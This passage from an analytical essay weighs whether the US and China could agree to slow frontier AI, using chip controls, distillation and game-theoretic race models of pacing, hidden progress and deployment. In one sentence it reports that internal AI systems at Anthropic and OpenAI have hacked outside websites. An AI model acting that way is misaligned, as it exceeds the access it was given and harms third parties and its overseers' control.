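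The United States probably has a larger lead in money and chips than in models. Private AI investment in the United States was $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford index. Bloomberg Intelligence reports that American developers use plentiful Nvidia chips to push performance as far as possible, while Chinese developers get by on less computing power and may give up some performance. In a September interview for *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026), Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap between the two countries' models "narrow and fragile".

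None of these figures converts directly into g. A seven-month lead might be decisive if superintelligence is a year away, but might hardly matter if it is fifteen years away, when computing power and investment would count for more. Two governments could therefore agree on every test score and still disagree about who would win a race if they expect superintelligence at different times.

### Chips and borrowed answers

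The US government can widen or preserve the American lead by restricting China's access to chips, and American companies can help by stopping Chinese developers from learning from their models. Both efforts intensified in late 2026.

For several years Chinese companies could rent advanced Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. Since 19 November 2026, a US Commerce Department rule has required licences for arrangements that give Chinese companies large amounts of this computing power. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

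Distillation means training a model on answers from a more capable one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted this way from American models, and that American firms help supply the data. Analysts quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) think efficiency is also part of the explanation. A recent delay at the Chinese company Z.AI offers some evidence that distillation matters. The company had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, and one person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that American safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay. Z.AI also released a smaller model that month which the company says matches systems three or four times as large, and this points to efficiency as well.

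The effect of a US slowdown depends partly on how much China relies on distillation. A developer that learns mainly from a rival's answers can approach the frontier but will struggle to pass it. If the United States stopped advancing, that developer would soon run out of better answers to learn from. But if Chinese companies are improving mostly by their own methods, they would overtake the United States if it paused and China did not. The more credible the House committee's finding is, the less the United States would risk by slowing first, although the committee's chairmen cite the finding as a reason to compete harder.

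Chip controls have opposing effects on the follower's choice. They widen the gap, which makes a mutual pause less attractive to the follower. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a gap of 0.2 instead of 0.1 raises the follower's threshold from 2.79 to 3.56. But a country short of chips also gains less from racing. If racing alone added only 0.05 to the follower's capability instead of 0.15, with the gap still at 0.1 and the risk still at 15 per cent, its threshold would fall from 2.79 to 0.92. This variation is only an illustration, because Roussel and colleagues give both countries the same boost. Controls therefore help a slowdown most if they limit a sudden dash for superintelligence and leave China's ordinary use of AI alone.

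US restrictions on computing power also affect what each government believes about the other. Geopolitechs, whose author has taken part in unofficial talks between experts from the two countries, reports that many Chinese analysts find it hard to trust proposals for safety cooperation while Washington tightens these restrictions. The restrictions may lower Beijing's confidence that Washington will hold back, at a time when a wider gap means Beijing needs more of that confidence.

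The controls will not work forever. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that American control over key technologies will weaken by half in five to ten years, and say that enforcement already has gaps. A Reuters review of public tender documents found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services. If the controls are losing their value, Washington has a reason to use them in bargaining soon, while Beijing has a reason to wait. The financial journalist Sebastian Mallaby told The Wire China that he thinks the controls have already failed and that the two countries should negotiate an agreement on AI safety.

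### Freezing the lead or closing it

Any agreement to slow AI must settle what happens to the American lead. A freeze at present levels preserves it, while a common ceiling that both countries eventually reach removes it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that neither is likely to satisfy both sides. Letting China catch up, as Plan A does, would make an agreement attractive to Beijing but unacceptable to Washington. A deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. He adds that inspections cannot help if one side dislikes the terms.

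The model by Roussel and colleagues can show when this problem has a solution. With an initial gap of 0.1 and the winner's advantage still at 1, a country's payoff if nobody races is its chance of winning safely. Each side will keep an agreement only if that chance is at least as high as its payoff from racing alone. A freeze gives the leader a 73 per cent chance and the follower 27 per cent, while a full catch-up gives each 50 per cent.

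| Loss from catastrophe (D) | Least the leader would accept | Least the follower would accept | Leader's chance in a deal that both prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 44% | no such deal |
| 2 | 51% | 34% | 51% to 66% |
| 3 | 37% | 25% | 37% to 75% |

When D is 1, Friedman is right. The follower rejects a freeze, the leader rejects a catch-up, and no compromise works because the lowest chances the two sides would accept add up to more than 100 per cent. When D is 2, each side still rejects the same option, though the leader comes very close to accepting parity. Both would accept a partial catch-up that left the leader with a 55 per cent chance. When D is 3, both sides prefer either a freeze or a catch-up to racing alone, and they argue only over which to choose.

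Fear of catastrophe can thus make a deal possible where inspections alone cannot. But a deal that brings the follower closer to the leader also lets it start a sprint from a better position. With D at 2, the follower would be tempted to break any agreement that left the leader's chance of winning above about 58 per cent, so some of the deals that seemed possible would not hold. Diplomats also cannot divide chances of winning directly. They would have to trade chips, access to research and the level and timing of any ceiling, without agreeing on the value of each.

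Friedman raises a further difficulty that the model cannot capture. China's leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI from an international project that exposed their research and limited their military. In that case, they would value sovereignty more than catching up.

### The objections from each capital

American critics object first to the effect on relative power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in a clip played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), said that China trails "substantially" and that the United States wants to keep its lead. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat, but argue that even rules both countries follow favour a fast follower, because they delay the leader while spreading its technology. They cite as a precedent Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share nuclear materials and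 expertise for civilian use. Some of what was shared ended up in weapons programmes. They want the United States to advance as quickly as possible and deny China chips, software, cloud access and talent.

The Atoms for Peace example counts against sharing technology more than against a common limit, since two countries can accept a limit without sharing technology. The case for denying China chips also relies on two claims that are in tension. Its proponents say that nobody can inspect or cap computing power well enough to enforce a treaty, yet their own policy requires Washington to track chips around the world, including those already sold. Denial has the advantage of not needing Beijing's consent. But if chips get past export controls as easily as its proponents describe, denial will not preserve the lead for long either.

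Others accept talks but not concessions. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) opposes any exchange of "chips for safety", in which Washington would ease export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. It notes that when the two governments first discussed AI in 2024, the American side brought technical experts to talk about extreme risks, while the Chinese side wanted the controls lifted. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, as summarised in ThinkTankWeekly's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (2026), recommends tightening export controls to widen the American lead and deprive Beijing of leverage.

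The corresponding fear in China is that a treaty would make second place permanent. In The Diplomat's *The United States, China, and the Future of Arms Control* (2020), Tong Zhao, a specialist in Chinese nuclear policy, described Chinese strategists as deeply sceptical of arms control, which they saw as a tool of the stronger side. He was writing about nuclear weapons, but Geopolitechs reports a similar suspicion about AI among some Chinese observers, who think the United States seeks negotiations when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is overwhelming. An observer who believes this will treat an American offer to slow down as a sign that the lead is shrinking, and therefore a reason to keep going. Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with a scholar at Fudan University, presents American restrictions since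 the first Trump administration as one continuing campaign to constrain Chinese industry.

China Books Review's *Before parity* accepts part of this logic. It argues from the history of nuclear weapons that credible talks on controlling AI will have to wait until Beijing has comparable capabilities. Until then, it proposes that both countries observe a period of "defensive catch-up" whenever a new model goes well beyond the state of the art. China would be bound in the same way if it took the lead. This would give the country that is behind time to strengthen its defences, which would make a temporary lead less dangerous and raise S, the payoff for holding back alone. Waiting for parity is riskier, because the race would continue in the meantime and American policy aims to prevent parity.

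Beijing may also value the prize less than Washington assumes. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not aiming for AGI, though the armed forces and security agencies have their own plans. If a safe win were worth half as much to Beijing as to Washington, the same catastrophe would be twice as large relative to the prize, so a D of 2 for Washington would be 4 for Beijing. The follower in the example would then join a pause even if the pause froze the American lead. That conclusion depends on Chinese leaders continuing to see superintelligence as a distant aim, and a visible American breakthrough could change their minds.

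## Slowing down as a choice made again and again

In most of the models so far, each country decides only once. A real slowdown would last for years, and either government could speed up whenever the other did. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two profit-maximising firms that can change their speed of development at any moment. They suggest in a footnote that the results might also apply to the United States and China, but they do not develop the idea.

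### Two speeds and a moving safety line

Each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (as fast as it can go). Its capability is the total of its past progress. Safety knowledge, such as alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1, regardless of what the firms do. Because g is less than 1, the capability of a firm that stays at full speed will eventually exceed safety knowledge.

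No disaster can occur while the leading firm's capability stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The chance of disaster per year, called the hazard, may be constant above that level or may grow as capability moves further past it. After a pause, systems already above the level remain dangerous until safety knowledge catches up with them.

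Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a similar account by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe only while its "safety range" stays ahead of its capabilities. Carlsmith's developer also has to find out where that limit is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms know it exactly.

A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways of playing:

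- **Racing** means going at full speed in every situation.
- **Pacing** depends on where the firms stand. Two firms that are level race up to the safety line and then move along it at speed g. If they are already above it, they pause until safety catches up, unless the wait would be too long to be worthwhile, in which case they race. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader chooses the best moment to stop and wait for it.

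Pacing therefore closes any lead, an outcome Friedman expected Washington to reject. In the model, a leading firm may accept losing its lead to escape the danger, provided it expects both firms to pace once they are level. A firm with a larger lead is less willing to wait for its rival to catch up.

### Three levels of danger

The calculation is simplest when the hazard above the line is a constant λ. Let r be the rate at which firms discount future profits. For two firms that start level on the safety line, the value of each course, in years of initial profit, is:

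Both pace forever: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Both race forever: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Racing makes profits grow faster, but the hazard acts like an extra discount on the future. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

If safety knowledge advances half as fast as a firm at full speed (g = 0.5), and joint progress at full speed would raise profits by 2 per cent a year (α − β = 0.02), the hazard must be at least 1 per cent a year.

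A comparison of payoffs does not usually reveal what players will do, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that this one also marks the lower of two boundaries between equilibria. A firm that starts level and races can never fall behind, so it is sure of at least the value of a joint race whatever its rival does. If a joint race is worth more than pacing, nothing the rival does can hold it to pacing. The upper boundary is (1 − g)α. With α = 0.10 and β = 0.08, it is 5 per cent a year:

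| Hazard | In the example | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 1% a year | Racing only |
| Between the two | 1% to 5% a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 5% a year | Pacing only |

When the hazard is above the upper boundary, always racing is no longer the best strategy, even against a rival that never slows down. A leader at the safety line would do better to pace for a while, because the safe interval is worth more than the part of the lead it gives up. If the hazard grows with distance from the line, the same boundaries apply to an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make a race starting from the line worth the same as it is under the growing hazard.

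The middle region is (1 − g)β wide, so it widens as a rival's progress does more harm. If β rose from 0.08 almost to 0.10 in the example, the lower boundary would fall almost to zero and the upper one would stay at 5 per cent. Two governments that care mostly about relative power are close to this case. They gain little from joint progress, so both would prefer pacing even when the danger is low, but they could still end up racing.

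### Why the middle region resembles a stag hunt

In the middle region, both firms prefer pacing together to racing together, but each does better by racing if its rival always races. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a leader that has just reached the safety line and a follower slightly behind. If the follower will pace after it catches up, the leader is better off waiting. If the follower will keep racing, waiting brings only a brief period of safety, and the leader loses its advantage. Waiting then gives the leader a payoff of 0.3396, against 0.3448 from racing at once, so the leader races even though the difference is only 1.5 per cent.

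The resemblance depends on each firm's ability to respond. Suppose the firms in the earlier example had to choose a speed once and keep it forever, with a hazard of 2 per cent and a discount rate of 5 per cent. Pacing together would be worth 25 to each firm, and racing together 20. A firm that raced while its rival paced would get 100, and the rival would get 10. That is a prisoner's dilemma, and the same holds throughout the middle region. If the rival can see the race begin and join it, however, the firm that starts it gets only 20. Each firm then chooses whether to race or to keep pacing as long as the other does, and a firm that expects the other to pace prefers to pace too, since 25 is more than 20.

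*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found a similar middle range in a model of two states. In each period, a state can use a risky technology or wait until it understands the technology better. In its calculations, the gap between the safest and most dangerous equilibria is widest when the temptation to cut corners is moderate, because each state then holds back only if it expects the other to.

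UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports a more hopeful result from a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and everyone may be better off. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, one firm's slowdown has that effect only if its rival is already inclined to pace.

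### Safety research, patience and the cost of starting late

Faster safety progress favours pacing, because firms that keep to the line give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the boundaries fall from 1 and 5 per cent to 0.4 and 2 per cent. At a hazard of 3 per cent, where both strategies had been equilibria, only pacing remains one. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance from the line, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

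Stafford and colleagues found that safety research can also backfire. In one of their examples, two moderately hostile states both use their most powerful AI if the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17 per cent. Above 17 per cent the trailing state waits, and above 20 per cent the leader waits as well. Research that cut the risk per attempt from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would stop waiting.

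The two models are consistent because they deal with different kinds of safety research. Research that moves the line outward lets developers go further without danger, which makes restraint more attractive. Research that only makes crossing the line less dangerous encourages developers to cross it, and this can do harm in Fudenberg and Koh's model too. If such research lowered the hazard in the example from 2 to 0.9 per cent a year, pacing would no longer be an equilibrium, and firms that would have faced no risk would instead face a 0.9 per cent risk every year, indefinitely.

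Patience helps only if the danger grows as a race goes on, because a patient firm gives more weight to the high hazards it would face later. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the line, the boundaries do not depend on the discount rate.

Two firms that have raced past the line must pause until safety catches up, and they bear the risk throughout the wait. In the example, the longest worthwhile pause is about nine years with a hazard of 2 per cent and just over two years with a hazard of 1.2 per cent. When g is 0.5, each year of racing beyond the line adds a year to the pause, so two firms that would have agreed to slow down early may no longer want to.

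### The threat of future racing

Fudenberg and Koh also let firms base their choices on everything that has happened, not only on their current positions. Each firm can then adopt a grim trigger strategy, pacing as long as the other does and racing forever after any departure. This sustains permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as a joint race, provided that the hazard never exceeds the upper boundary. If racing were more dangerous than that, a firm might not want to carry out its threat to race, so the threat would be less believable.

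Pacing becomes possible at the same level of danger with or without the threat, which is 1 per cent a year in the example. The grim trigger works for a wider range of profit functions, but a single false alarm would start a permanent race. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model never misread each other. Governments sometimes do, so they would need a milder, reversible response.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants who chose unsafe development in the first round were more likely to choose it later. If this exploratory finding holds up, the opening months of a slowdown could have a lasting effect.

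Long-term cooperation need not be safe, either. Fudenberg and Koh show that when α exceeds r + λ, as it does in the example, both firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. The firms care only about their own profits, so they accept some danger to the public in return for growth. A firm that also counted the harm to others would find pacing more attractive.

A country that is behind can also use the threat of racing to bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of leadership are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two countries is neither too large nor too small.

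### Hidden progress

A firm can respond only to what it sees, and AI companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it, which is when the rival first learns of it. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react, and keeps that lead afterwards.

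Above the upper boundary, firms can sustain pacing with any lag. Below the lower boundary, they cannot sustain it at all. In between, there is a longest lag at which pacing survives. The following figures apply Fudenberg and Koh's formula to the example, with r = 0.05, g = 0.5, α = 0.10 and β = 0.08:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 1.1% | 7.5 months |
| 1.5% | 3.1 years |
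| 2% | 6.5 years |
| 3% | 14 years |
| 5% or more | Any |

A lag also makes it costly to hold back while the other side races. Suppose that each firm either races or paces until it sees the other racing. With a hazard of 2 per cent, R is 25 and P is 20 as before, while the lag determines T and S:

| Lag | T | S | Confidence needed (p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 0% |
| 6 months | 20.4 | 19.5 | 10% |
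| 1 year | 20.8 | 19.0 | 18% |
| 3 years | 22.4 | 17.4 | 50% |
| 5 years | 23.9 | 16.1 | 78% |

With no lag, a firm loses nothing by trying to pace, because it can start racing the moment its rival does. The longer it takes to find out that its rival is racing, the more trust matters. These figures are an illustration, not Fudenberg and Koh's own, and assume that markets change slowly. If the discount rate, the hazard and both profit rates were ten times as high, a six-month lag would require the same 78 per cent confidence that a five-year lag requires here.

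Two of the model's assumptions make hidden progress look less serious than it may be for governments. The first is that only deployed systems can cause a disaster, but internal AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI have already hacked outside websites. The second is that no firm ever wins for good, so one that falls behind earns less but stays in business and can keep developing AI. If superintelligence gave its owner the decisive advantage that Aschenbrenner expects, pacing would depend on detecting a breakout before it succeeded.

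*Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that can stop development but never restart it. Stopping ends the danger from further development at once, but a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. If there is no delay and no doubt that both firms are rational, neither goes past the point at which it would stop if its rival stood still, because a firm that stops there knows that the other will see it and stop too. If delays are long, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes. In the paper's numerical example, this equilibrium exists when news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive, if one unit of time is a year.

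Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that the rival might be the kind of firm that never stops. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster. If it is high, two rational firms will probably stop. At intermediate levels of trust, both outcomes are possible, and quicker detection can make matters worse before it makes them better. Two firms that have agreed to stop on the same day will each be tempted to continue until it sees the other stop, and quicker detection strengthens that temptation by shortening the wait. But it also encourages a firm to stop first, because a rational rival will follow sooner.

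If a firm in the example sees about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational, stopping on an agreed day fails once the average delay falls below about 2.3 years. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay is under about seven months, so both firms race when it is between those two figures. Such slight trust can matter because the hazard in this example is so high that a race would last only a year on average before disaster. The exact delays are therefore a poor guide to the United States and China. Countries would be less tempted to wait for proof in a slowdown that either side could end, since a country that stopped on time could start again if the other did not stop.

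### When it is dangerous to know a rival's progress

Some older models reach the opposite conclusion about openness. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins and causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

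Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Know nobody's | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

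The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that does not know whether it is strong or weak cannot tell whether cutting corners would help. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner takes risks only if both teams are weak. When everyone's capability is public, the winner takes risks whenever its rival is close behind, even if both are strong. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge in three of the four rows, but safer in the row where enmity is moderate and capability varies little.

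In this contest the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a small lead only raises the chance of winning, by an amount that depends on how decisive the race is. In the paper's main example, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when the race is decisive enough that a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65 per cent chance of victory. In a less decisive race, cutting corners gains little even against a close rival, and both sides cut fewer corners when they know the rival is far ahead or behind.

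Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviets had four. Accurate information might have prevented that build-up. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, publicly showed Washington that it was narrowly behind, which accelerated the American satellite programme. These cases make the mechanism plausible but do not test it, since the countries differed in many ways besides what they knew.

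Emery-Xu and colleagues think the race for the atomic bomb became more decisive as the goal got closer. In a race like that, openness is most useful early and most dangerous near the end. Their result also depends on the rivals being close. Stafford and colleagues model states that can always see each other's progress, and find that a race can be safer when the rivals are level than when one is behind. If enmity is high and the laggard's cruder technology has a fair chance of working, the laggard gambles on it. Once it catches up, the same state can achieve as much with less risk, so it becomes more careful.

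In the older models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu, teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other's choices, so learning about a rival can only change how hard they compete. Both papers acknowledge this limitation. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of trust and agreements, and Emery-Xu and colleagues expect information to play a different role where agreements are possible. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, information helps because a firm that sees its rival speed up can do the same, and the prospect of that response discourages both from speeding up.

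The two sets of results also concern different facts. A country in a slowdown needs to know whether its rival is staying under the limit. It does not need to know how good the rival's best methods are or how quickly the rival could win a race, and that knowledge would be dangerous if the slowdown collapsed when the two countries were close. Inspections that showed whether the rival was complying, but little else, would keep most of the benefit of openness with less of the danger.

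## Deploying existing systems during the slowdown

Under Plan A and similar proposals, hospitals, factories and offices would keep adopting existing AI systems while frontier development slowed or stopped. The benefits of using these systems raise R, the value of mutual restraint. But wide use also raises T, because it brings data centres, skilled workers and revenue that would put a country in a stronger position if it returned to racing.

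### How deployment changes the payoffs

In the 4-3-2-0 example, the belief threshold is 2/3. Suppose that using existing AI in medicine, industry and services adds one point to R and nothing to the other payoffs. The threshold falls to 2 / (2 + 2), or 1/2. If deployment also makes a breakout faster and so raises T from 3 to 3.5, the threshold rises to 2 / (1.5 + 2), or about 57 per cent. These numbers and the others in the table are illustrations, not estimates:

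| Effect of deployment | R | T | P | S | Confidence needed (p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| Mutual restraint pays more | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| Breakout also pays somewhat more | 5 | 3.5 | 2 | 0 | 57% |
| Breakout gains as much as restraint | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| Breakout pays somewhat more, but the other side can respond | 5 | 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 50% |

In the last row, the country that held back also has data centres full of chips, and can switch them to research once it sees its rival racing. This makes holding back alone less dangerous, and so raises S, but only if the country notices the breakout in time.

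A country can also race and sell AI services at once, as the United States does now. If deployment is worth as much to a racing country as to one that holds back, it adds the same amount to all four payoffs and leaves the threshold unchanged. A catastrophe would end those benefits, but accounting for this lowers the crossover only slightly. In the catastrophe model with W = 10 and D = 90, a benefit of 5 available only through a pause lowered the crossover from 10 to 5 per cent. If a racing country would receive the same benefit until it lost control of its AI, the crossover is 10 / (10 + 90 + 5), or about 9.5 per cent.

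Deployment therefore supports restraint mainly through the benefits that racing would displace. The two compete most clearly for computing power, which is also why interim returns can favour the normal pace in RAND's model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly in 2025 between research and development and serving roughly a billion users. Under the rule that Daniel Kokotajlo favours, which reserves 80 per cent for customers, OpenAI could serve them with 60 per cent more computing power without adding chips. Customers would probably use it, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports tight supply and a rise of about 30 per cent in the hourly price of AI chips.

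### Inventing a technology and spreading it

The value of this middle step also depends on where national power comes from. If it comes mostly from having the best model first, years of using older models are a poor substitute. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, argue that AI is more like electricity than like nuclear weapons or aircraft carriers. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology because it keeps improving, has uses in many industries, and delivers its full benefits only when other technologies change too. Factories saved little energy by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. Productivity rose later, after owners rebuilt their factories to give each machine its own motor.

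Ding and Dafoe apply the same idea to armed forces. They expect a general-purpose technology to affect military power slowly and across many activities, partly by making civilian industry more productive. Countries with a strong civilian base of engineers, companies and infrastructure gain the most. Russia's military pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but the country's electrical industry was too weak to take full advantage of electrification. Russia's electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Ding and Dafoe also compare how the two countries adopted submarines, a much narrower technology, to check whether something other than electricity explained the gap.

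Ding later made a similar argument about economies in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. One of his examples, summarised by the Foundation for American Innovation, is Japan, which led in semiconductors and consumer electronics in the 1980s but never overtook the United States. The United States had more software engineers and computer scientists and spread computers more widely through its workforce. Reviewing the book for the IMF's magazine in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, Wellisz (2024) draws the lesson that no country can monopolise a technology like AI and that broad adoption matters more than exclusive control of the frontier.

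If this is right, a country gives up less by slowing down than it may fear, and gains less by breaking out. But the historical cases all involve technologies that people had to install and learn to use. The automated scientists that Aschenbrenner expects might do much of that work themselves, which could shrink the delay from decades to a few years. We can't tell from the history of electricity whether that will happen. The theory is more convincing for today's AI, which companies still have to fit into their existing work.

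Slow diffusion can also make a slowdown harder to sustain. If most of the gains from existing AI take ten years to arrive, a government that reviews the agreement after two will see many of its drawbacks but few of its benefits. R might then be high over the whole period and still look low when somebody proposes to leave.

### Which country uses AI more widely

*America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026) starts from Ding's argument and concludes that China may be years ahead. China uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined. It has 18 fully automated port terminals and is building 27 more, and 260 of its hospitals use DeepSeek's models. In America and Europe, 40 per cent of firms have brought AI into their work, often superficially. Klaassen and McDonald cite an MIT report in which 95 per cent of American deployments had no measurable effect on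 profit or loss.

They give no matching figure for Chinese firms, and much of their evidence concerns robots and automated cranes, which differ greatly from the general-purpose systems a slowdown would limit. According to ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding himself reads the evidence the other way and thinks China is much worse at spreading technology than most accounts suggest.

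Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. This overstates the difference in use between the two countries, because the American companies sell worldwide and many Chinese models are free to download. Chinese use is also growing fast. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports a forecast by the China Telecom Research Institute that the country will process 100 quadrillion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) in 2026 and more than 35 quintillion in 2030. This would mean growth of more than fourfold a year. However, a token from a small, cheap model counts as much as one from a frontier system, so the total is a poor measure of how much useful work the models do.

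None of these figures measures the same thing in both countries. China seems to be ahead in automating physical work, and the United States in selling AI software.

People in China also trust AI more than Americans do, by 72 per cent to 32 per cent in the 2025 Edelman survey that Klaassen and McDonald cite. That trust should help deployment, but it may weaken the motive for a slowdown. When researchers asked students at elite Chinese universities about threats to human existence, misaligned AI came last, well behind nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. A survey of students is weak evidence about leaders, but if China's leaders share that view, they will see less reason to stop racing.

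### Who would want a longer slowdown

A country that is better at using AI has more to gain from each year of a slowdown, but whether its rival objects depends on how much the rival cares about relative position. Suppose existing AI adds 3 points a year to the stronger deployer's economy and 2 to the weaker deployer's. If both governments care only about their own growth, both want the slowdown to continue. If each subtracts half of its rival's gain from its own, the stronger deployer scores 2 and the weaker 0.5, and both still want it to continue. If each subtracts all of its rival's gain, they score 1 and −1, and the weaker deployer wants the slowdown to end.

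Uncertainty about which country would gain more from deploying existing systems might make agreement easier. If Washington believes Ding and Beijing believes Klaassen and McDonald, each expects to gain more than the other and can accept a long slowdown. The agreement becomes more fragile as statistics come in and one government learns that it was wrong.

A government's interests may also differ from those of its AI companies. If the frontier stopped advancing, developers of open-weight models, now only a few months behind, could soon offer much the same abilities for less. American hospitals and manufacturers would benefit from the lower prices, while OpenAI and Anthropic would lose much of their ability to charge more. The two companies might therefore lobby to end a slowdown that was making the country as a whole richer.

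A strong deployer can also gain more from a better model, because its companies have already learned to use the old one. It may want a long slowdown and still prepare carefully for its end.

### How many chips would keep running

Epoch AI measures computing power by how many Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, would match it. The figures below are for the end of 2025. The last row extends OpenAI's even split between research and customers to the other four companies, which is only a rough assumption:

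| Computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| All AI chips sold worldwide | 20 million |
| Chips probably in operation | 12 to 16 million |
| Five leading American developers | 6.1 million |
| Research and development at those five | 3.1 million |

The five companies are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. If all five stopped research and development entirely, between three-quarters and four-fifths of the world's working AI chips would be unaffected, and the companies could use their freed chips to serve customers. Chinese laboratories and smaller companies also use some of the remaining chips for research, so a worldwide limit would affect more chips. Even so, most of the world's AI capacity could keep running through a strict slowdown.

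Anyone planning a breakout could also draw on those chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes one of China's largest AI sites, which Huawei has equipped with servers designed for both training and running large models. A data centre like this could serve hospitals one week and train a forbidden model the next. A company that kept to the 80/20 rule and then moved every chip to research would multiply its research computing power by five. With OpenAI's 2025 split, the same move would only double it. The company would end up with the same research computing power either way, but it would have done less research before the switch if it had kept to the rule.

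The reserve is very unevenly divided. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. (The Global Times article gives 46 and 21 per cent, but for all computing.) Cottier and Bye put the Huawei site at roughly 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. An American breakout could therefore use far more chips than a Chinese one, and China would be less able to respond. This makes Beijing's S lower than Washington's and raises the confidence Beijing needs. Washington's smaller worry is that it may not know where all of China's chips are. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, though the figure could be as low as 290,000 or as high as 1.6 million.

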